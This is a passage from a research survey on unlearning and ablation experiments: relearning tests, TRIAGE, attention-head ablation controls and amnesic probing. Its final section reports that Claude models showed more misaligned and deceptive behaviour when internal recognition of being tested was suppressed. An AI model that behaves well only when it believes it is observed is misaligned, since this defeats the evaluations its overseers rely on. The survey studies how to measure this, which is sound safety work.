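The first method changes what the model's MLP blocks output on the removed material. The second does the same but avoids changes along the few directions in which activations vary most. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes these dominant directions and that retraining easily reverses the change. In a simplified model of training, they estimate the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction $k$ as

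$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose two directions have variances of 4 and 0.04, and $cT = 1$. Retraining then reverses 98% of the change along the first and only 4% along the second.

By the same formula, a hundred times as much retraining would reverse 98% of the second change too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that this wouldn't happen, because corrections from different examples would largely cancel out along such directions. Their experiments show that recovery is slower within a limited amount of retraining. The experiments did not include a model that had never had the knowledge, so it is unclear whether such a model would also reach 31.6%.

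Slow recovery may also mean that the model is hard to retrain. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) added terms to NPO that flatten the loss around the model's weights, so that each retraining step on the removed material has less effect. During retraining, accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 26% to 51% with ordinary NPO but stayed at 26% with the extra terms.

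The extra terms make training on the material less effective without targeting the stored knowledge, so a model could keep all of its knowledge and still produce this flat curve. In a related experiment, the share of harmful answers rose from 1% after light retraining to 52.5% after the heaviest, close to the 55% to 56% of two other defences. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly describe their method as slowing harmful retraining rather than preventing it.

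### TRIAGE: telling resistance from collapse

In September 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou, in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, proposed looking at how unlearning changes a model internally as well as at its scores. Their main measure starts with how sensitive the model's loss on a set of texts is to each weight:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{C}}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

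where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of texts, $L(x)$ is the loss on text $x$ and $\theta_i$ is a weight. They put these values into one long vector for the original model and another for the unlearned model. The size of the difference, as a percentage of the size of the original vector, is what they call the CoFi shift.

An ideal unlearning method would cause a large shift on the removed material and little shift on related material that the model should keep or on general text. RMU came closest among 12 methods on WMDP with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it shifted related material nearly as much as the removed material (6.04% versus 7.05%). The shift on general text was 0.24%.

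Ataee and Triantafillou then ran a relearning test on 11 of these unlearned models, or checkpoints. The checkpoints fell into three groups:

| Checkpoints | Shift on removed material | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | At most 0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | $-0.2$ to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

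The first and last groups both regained almost no accuracy. Unlearning had hardly changed the first group, so those models still had their original accuracy and nothing to regain. The last group had collapsed, with accuracy at chance on the removed material and poor results on related and general questions. A relearning score alone could make these models look highly resistant to relearning, but the large shift on general text reveals the collapse.

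The same confusion arises with image generators. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that a model regained none of a removed concept but also produced much worse images in general.

Across the 11 checkpoints, the shift on the removed material had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained ($p = 0.03$). Checkpoints with larger internal changes tended to recover more, but they would be expected to recover less if the change measured how much knowledge the method had removed. Part of the correlation comes from the first group, where the checkpoints had not changed and so had no lost accuracy to regain. Recovery also depends on how much accuracy a model lost. The DPO checkpoint shifted slightly more than the RMU one, but it had lost only 9.3% of its accuracy on the removed material, compared with 48.4% for RMU, so it had much less to regain.

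Ataee and Triantafillou say that a shift may reflect removal, suppression or a change in how the model reaches the knowledge, so it does not show that the knowledge is gone. Most methods caused almost no shift on TOFU and on the news articles in MUSE, which could mean either that the unlearning failed or that removing recently learned facts takes only a small change. TRIAGE is most useful for identifying collapsed models. Its relearning test would be more informative with a control that never had the knowledge.

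### Removing a theorem and deriving it again

Most unlearning research aims to keep private, copyrighted or dangerous material out of a model's answers. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes using unlearning to test whether a model can produce new scientific results or only recombine what it remembers. The paper describes a method but reports no experiments.

1. Choose a known result $T$, such as a theorem of moderate difficulty.
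2. List its "forget-closure": every statement, paraphrase and proof of $T$, the lemmas that lead to it, longer chains of reasoning that reconstruct it, and other formulations with the same answer.
3. Unlearn the whole list.
4. Check that the knowledge is gone, using questions about the removed material, probes of the model's activations and relearning tests.
5. Give the model a set of permitted axioms and tools, and ask it to derive $T$.
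6. Have a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, accept or reject the result.

Yang also suggests a version for algorithms. A model would forget the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method, a fast way to find a word in a text, and then try to design an efficient search procedure. It would succeed if its procedure passed hidden test cases and a running-time check. For both versions, Yang would report how often the model succeeds, how much removed material still leaks out, and whether it keeps its unrelated abilities.

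It is hard to decide what belongs on the list of things to unlearn. One example is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. In the proof, we multiply together any finite set of primes and add 1. Some prime divides the result, and it can't be in the set, because dividing by any prime in the set leaves a remainder of 1. If unlearning removes only the theorem, the model may still have this proof. If unlearning removes the proof as well, the model still has the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, which is most of what it needs to prove the theorem. If unlearning removes that fact too, the model can prove the fact again from the basic rules of arithmetic.

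The theorem also follows from those rules, as it must follow from the axioms if it is provable at all. A list of everything from which $T$ follows would therefore include the axioms and leave the model nothing to work with. Yang avoids this by permitting some axioms and tools, but the experimenter has to choose which ones. That choice determines how hard the task is, so a model might pass with one reasonable list and fail with another.

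Each outcome of a small pilot would have more than one possible explanation, although Yang writes that even small pilots would give "decisive evidence either way". If the model succeeds, it may have constructed the proof, or it may have remembered it because the unlearning was incomplete. The proof assistant can't distinguish these cases because it checks only whether the proof is valid. The results from *PrivUn* make incomplete unlearning a serious possibility. Lean's library of known results would also have to exclude the removed theorem and lemmas, or the model could look them up.

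If the model fails, it may be unable to derive the theorem, or the unlearning may have damaged its arithmetic or its ability to write formal proofs. Suppression could also cause the failure. Many unlearning methods train a model not to write certain statements, and this task requires it to prove one of them, so the model might be capable of the reasoning and still avoid the conclusion.

Yang expects the test to become stricter as unlearning improves. That seems right, but better unlearning would not settle how much material the list should include. A model trained from scratch without the listed material would be a useful comparison, though training one is expensive and still requires the same list.

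Open problems offer a more direct way to answer Yang's original question, because a model can't remember a proof that nobody has found. Models have since proved open theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). This shows that AI models can help produce new results, without anyone having to remove anything from their memory.

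A removal test could still show which stored knowledge a derivation needs. Suppose a model proves Euclid's theorem in 80 of 100 attempts. It succeeds in 78 after it unlearns an unrelated fact about triangles, but in only 30 if it instead unlearns that every integer above 1 has a prime divisor. If its other abilities are intact and a relearning test suggests that the fact is gone, the model probably relied on the stored fact and often failed to derive the fact once it was removed.

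An unchanged success rate would be harder to interpret, because the theorem has other proofs. One uses the Fermat numbers (3, 5, 17, 257 and so on), no two of which share a prime factor, so each adds at least one new prime. A model that forgets Euclid's argument could use this proof instead. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to remove both.

A Lean proof identifies the library results it uses, but a model may also need knowledge that the proof doesn't mention in order to find it, such as an analogy with a different problem. Removing that knowledge could make the model fail.

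## Controls that separate a specific cause from general damage

A model may fail after a removal because it has lost the part that an explanation names, or because the removal has disrupted the rest of the model. The drop in performance alone doesn't show which of these happened. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examines what else an experimenter needs before attributing the drop to the named part. Huang zeroed single attention heads in GPT-2 small and tested the model on completing a repeated list. The prompt gave four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the correct answer was the fourth word.

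### Checking what the code removed

Each head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers at each position. The attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads and multiplies them by a matrix, which mixes them into the 768 channels of the residual stream:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_h$$

where $z_h$ is head $h$'s output and $W_h$ is the part of the matrix that applies to it. To remove head $h$, the code has to set $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication. While auditing an existing program, Huang found that it instead blanked 64 channels of the layer's final output, after the mixing.

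Suppose two heads output $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, and the layer's two channels are $a + b = 5$ and $a - b = -1$. Removing the first head should change the channels to 3 and $-3$. Blanking the first channel instead gives 0 and $-1$, which deletes part of the second head's contribution and keeps part of the first's.

Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The results were much the same in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model. Nothing in the faulty results would have revealed the error, since blanking channels also damages the model and also produces a ranking. Huang's remedy is a set of automatic tests that run before the experiment. They check that the code zeroes exactly the requested numbers, leaves the other heads' outputs alone, and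 restores the model's original output when switched off. (The efficacy score in FUR, the method that unlearns reasoning steps, similarly checks that the training changed what it was meant to change.)

### A measure with room to move

GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the lists correctly and answered none of 200 addition problems correctly. Removing a head can't lower a score of 0%, so accuracy on addition wouldn't reveal any damage. Accuracy on the lists can fall, but only if the damage is large enough to make a different word the model's top prediction.

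Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. On the lists this averaged $-0.83$, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the logarithm by 0.412 on average, which would reduce the probability from 44% to 29%. The right word could easily still be the most likely one at 29%, in which case accuracy would not change.

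### Choosing and testing on separate data

Selecting the largest of many noisy measurements overstates the effects they measure. If none of the 144 heads had any effect and each measurement had a random error of about 0.05, the five highest measurements would average about 0.11. On new data, the same five heads would average about zero.

Huang chose the five heads using 100 lists and measured their effect on another 100. The figure of 0.412 comes from the second set, and the two sets' rankings of all 144 heads had a correlation of 0.974, so luck in the selection explains very little of the effect. However, both sets have the same artificial format, so this check can't show that the heads matter for copying in ordinary text.

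### Comparison with random heads

Removing any head might do some damage, so Huang compared the chosen five with 1,000 random sets of five. The random sets had an average effect of 0.029, and 90% of them fell between $-0.033$ and 0.113. Early layers may also be more fragile than late ones, and four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers. A second comparison therefore replaced each chosen head with another from its own layer, which gave an average of 0.051. None of the 1,000 draws in either comparison reached 0.412. The p-value is

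$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1} = \frac{0 + 1}{1000 + 1} \approx 0.001$$

where $B$ is the number of draws and $k$ is how many did at least as well as the chosen heads.

This test was easier to pass than the p-value suggests. Huang selected the heads because they had the largest effects, and the ranking hardly changed between the two sets of lists, so the chosen heads were almost certain to have larger effects than random ones. The comparison would be a harder test for heads that an explanation had identified on other grounds, such as what they attend to. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also compared the name movers with wrong sets of heads that did similar damage, which is a stricter control.

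### Disturbances of the same size

Even heads in the same layer add different amounts to the residual stream, and removing a larger output disturbs the stream more. Kousar and Zia (2026) controlled for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They studied an image classifier whose layers are either attention blocks or Mamba blocks, and the Mamba blocks process the parts of an image in sequence.

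Replacing a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$ is the same as adding $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the stream. For comparison, Kousar and Zia added a shuffled version of $\Delta$, with the same numbers in different channels. If $\Delta$ is $(3, -1, 0)$, the shuffled version might be $(0, 3, -1)$, which has the same length and enters at the same place but no longer matches what the block computed. The content effect of block $b$ is

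$$C_b = \text{accuracy}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{ablated}}$$

in percentage points, so a positive value means that the real ablation did more harm. Kousar and Zia used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged over ten shuffles per block.

In the smallest MambaVision model, the average content effect was $-0.016$ points (90% interval $-0.044$ to 0.016), well inside the margin of 0.10 set in advance for treating the two kinds of damage as equivalent. A ranking by ablation would have made the block whose removal did the most harm the most important in the model. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but shuffled disturbances at the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points.

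The method can detect a difference where there is one. Kousar and Zia ran it on two image models that use only attention, Swin-T and DeiT-Small:

| Model | Average drop from ablating a block (points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

The content share compares the typical size of the content effects with the typical size of the damage, after correcting for sampling noise. MambaVision-T's content share is close to Swin-T's. MambaVision-T's content effects are small largely because losing any one of its blocks does little damage.

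If the shuffled disturbance and ablation do equal damage, the size of the drop is not, by itself, evidence about what the block computes. Equal damage doesn't show that the block's content was useless, though, because the two could do equal harm for different reasons. Ablation removes the block's real output from the stream, while the shuffled disturbance leaves that output in place and adds noise to it.

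Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together, however, lowered performance by 20.58 points, about seven times the sum of the effects of ablating each block alone. Adding shuffled disturbances to the same six blocks lowered it by 7.81 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage to make the disturbances reinforce one another as the real ones do. The blocks' content therefore matters a good deal, but other blocks compensate when only one is missing.

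A random control can also do too much damage. Ablating the first layer of DeiT-Small lowered the score by 1.4 points, while the shuffled disturbances lowered it by 10.1, probably because shuffling puts large values into channels that normally hold small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the MambaVision test with disturbances that kept each value in its own channel and only flipped signs at random, and the average content effect was again close to zero. Single shuffles were also unreliable, since the content effect of Swin-T's first block was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

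### An unrelated task

Huang also measured how much removing each head lowered the probability of the right answer to the addition problems. Subtracting this from the effect on copying the lists gives a specificity score. The five heads scored 0.139, and removing them had about two thirds as much effect on addition as on copying. Random sets of heads scored 0.011 on average, but varied so much that 7.8% of them did as well as the chosen five.

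Huang then ran the experiment again with 500 examples per task, having committed to report the result either way. The effect on copying again exceeded that of every random set, but specificity fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the specificity score was 0.492, and no random set matched it.

Addition is a poor choice of unrelated task because GPT-2 small can't do it. It gave the right answers an average probability below 0.1%, and a change in such a small probability may reflect how the model handles digits or the question format. A task that the model performs well would better test whether the removal leaves its other abilities intact. FUR's specificity score comes closer to such a test because it counts how many answers to other questions stay the same.

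A failed specificity test also has two possible explanations. Removing the heads may disrupt the model in general, or the heads may do something that many tasks need, such as recording which word came before. In the second case, the heads would still be a real cause of the copying, but other tasks would depend on them too.

### The ladder from correlation to mechanism

Huang ranks causal claims about a part of a model from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column lists what each claim requires.

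| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The part's activity varies with the behaviour |
| Decodability | A classifier can read the relevant information from the part |
| Intervention effect | Changing the part changes the behaviour |
| Specific causal contribution | The change affects this behaviour much more than others |
| Mechanistic role | Further experiments establish what the part computes and how the model uses it |

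The five heads in GPT-2 small reach the third rung because removing them lowers performance on new lists more than removing other heads does. This specificity result doesn't support the fourth rung. Huang doesn't claim that the heads carry out the copying, and showing that would require other evidence, such as patching their activations between inputs. The evidence for the third rung is also limited, because Huang used only zero ablation, not mean or resampling ablation. Weakening the heads in steps, as in the dose experiments on self-repair, would show whether the effect grows smoothly or appears only at extreme values.

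### Random directions in amnesic probing

The gap between decodability and an intervention effect is the subject of an older method. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, a language model from Google that predicts words from the text on both sides. Researchers had trained probes to read grammatical properties from BERT's activations, and had often concluded that BERT uses those properties. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing them:

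1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Have BERT predict words from the altered activations.

Removing hundreds of directions will damage predictions whatever those directions contain. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives BERT's accuracy when the word it must predict is visible in the input. With no directions removed, accuracy is about 94%.

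| Property | Directions removed | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property removed, then supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
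| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

There is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech. Removing the broad part-of-speech categories lowered its prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. A probe could also identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions, so decoding a property isn't enough to show that the model uses it. Across the six properties, how well a probe could decode a property did not predict how much removing it mattered.

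Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, since removing information about them from BERT's activations lowered accuracy by 87 points. But removing random directions lowered it by 82 points, and both left accuracy close to the minimum. The activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves little information of any kind. When the experimenters hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, both removals left the same accuracy, 4.67%. That version of the experiment can't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

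One set of random directions is also a weak standard. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that, in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, keeping as few as three random directions could preserve the original performance or lose most of it, depending on which directions were chosen. If a single random removal happened to be unusually harmful, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the property being tested is irrelevant.

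### Restoring what the removal took away

Completely undoing a removal restores the original behaviour, whatever caused the change, so it only confirms that the code left nothing else altered. A more informative check restores the named part and leaves the rest of the damage in place. If the behaviour returns, the loss of that part is enough to explain the change.

Elazar and colleagues did this by giving BERT's final layer a label for the property they had removed, such as "noun", and training that layer to use it. With part-of-speech labels, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 92.7% (last column of the table above). With labels for grammatical relations, it rose only to 73.8%, so that removal had also taken out other useful information. Random removals can't show this, because they only measure how much damage to expect from removing a given number of directions.

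The extra training somewhat exaggerates the recovery. The same labels and training raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed, which explains the scores above 94%. The labels might also help any damaged model, even one that had never used parts of speech, because knowing that a missing word is a noun rules out most of the vocabulary. Supplying the same labels after a random removal would test this. If accuracy recovered just as well, the recovery would be little evidence of what the first removal had taken out.

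### Suppressing representations of being tested

Safety researchers use removal to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. A model can represent this internally without saying so in its output. Anthropic has looked for this unstated recognition in the assessments for its system cards (the capability and safety reports it publishes with new models), including the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025).

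*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the experiment on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's activations that were associated with tests, using sparse autoencoder features and comparisons between prompts that called a scenario fictional and prompts that called it real. They then steered the model away from these directions while it responded. The model said less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports a rate of misaligned behaviour of 0% before the steering and 8% after it.

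Later versions of the experiment produced similar results. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card reports "modest increases" in certain forms of bad behaviour, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic repeated the suppression on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's own review of the assessment, printed in its system card, lists among the main concerns that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than in recent earlier models.

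A random control is especially important here because a model that misbehaves 0% of the time can only get worse. A disturbance unrelated to tests would raise the rate if it made the model more erratic. The experimenter should steer by the same amount along many random directions. If these leave misbehaviour between 0% and 1%, an increase to 8% is unlikely to be general damage. If several of them also produce 8%, the increase is no evidence about test awareness.

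Steering a model in a random direction can have a sizeable effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the language model OLMo towards or away from social events in the stories it wrote. At one strength, a random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with this random direction, steering towards social events raised the measure by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes would be about $+17$ and $-24$, which would make steering away look like the stronger intervention. The paper describes its single random direction as a limited control.

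If suppression increases misbehaviour clearly more than such controls do, this supports the claim that something along the suppressed directions was holding misbehaviour down in these scenarios, but it doesn't show that the cause was recognition of a test. According to Hua, one of the features associated with tests in Sonnet 4.5 was an "AI safety" feature, and a model that represents safety less strongly might behave worse even if it didn't represent whether the situation was real. Suppressing directions for other meaningful concepts, including safety in settings that are plainly real, would help distinguish these explanations. *Balancing rigor and utility* calls 8% the more realistic figure, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the auditors still invented the scenarios and steering puts the model in a state that ordinary use may never produce.

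Some later assessments measure evaluation awareness more than its effects. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) compares activations on tests and real sessions and asks the model how realistic each transcript seems. It concludes that awareness has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (November 2026) criticises the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model connected internal signs of test awareness to a choice that Mythos 5.2 made, but cheema found almost no estimate of how the awareness changed its behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a judge's reading of activations is closer to evidence that awareness can be decoded than to a measurement of what happens when it is changed. Suppressing the awareness in the same scenarios and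 resampling the responses, with random directions suppressed as a control, would measure the effect directly.
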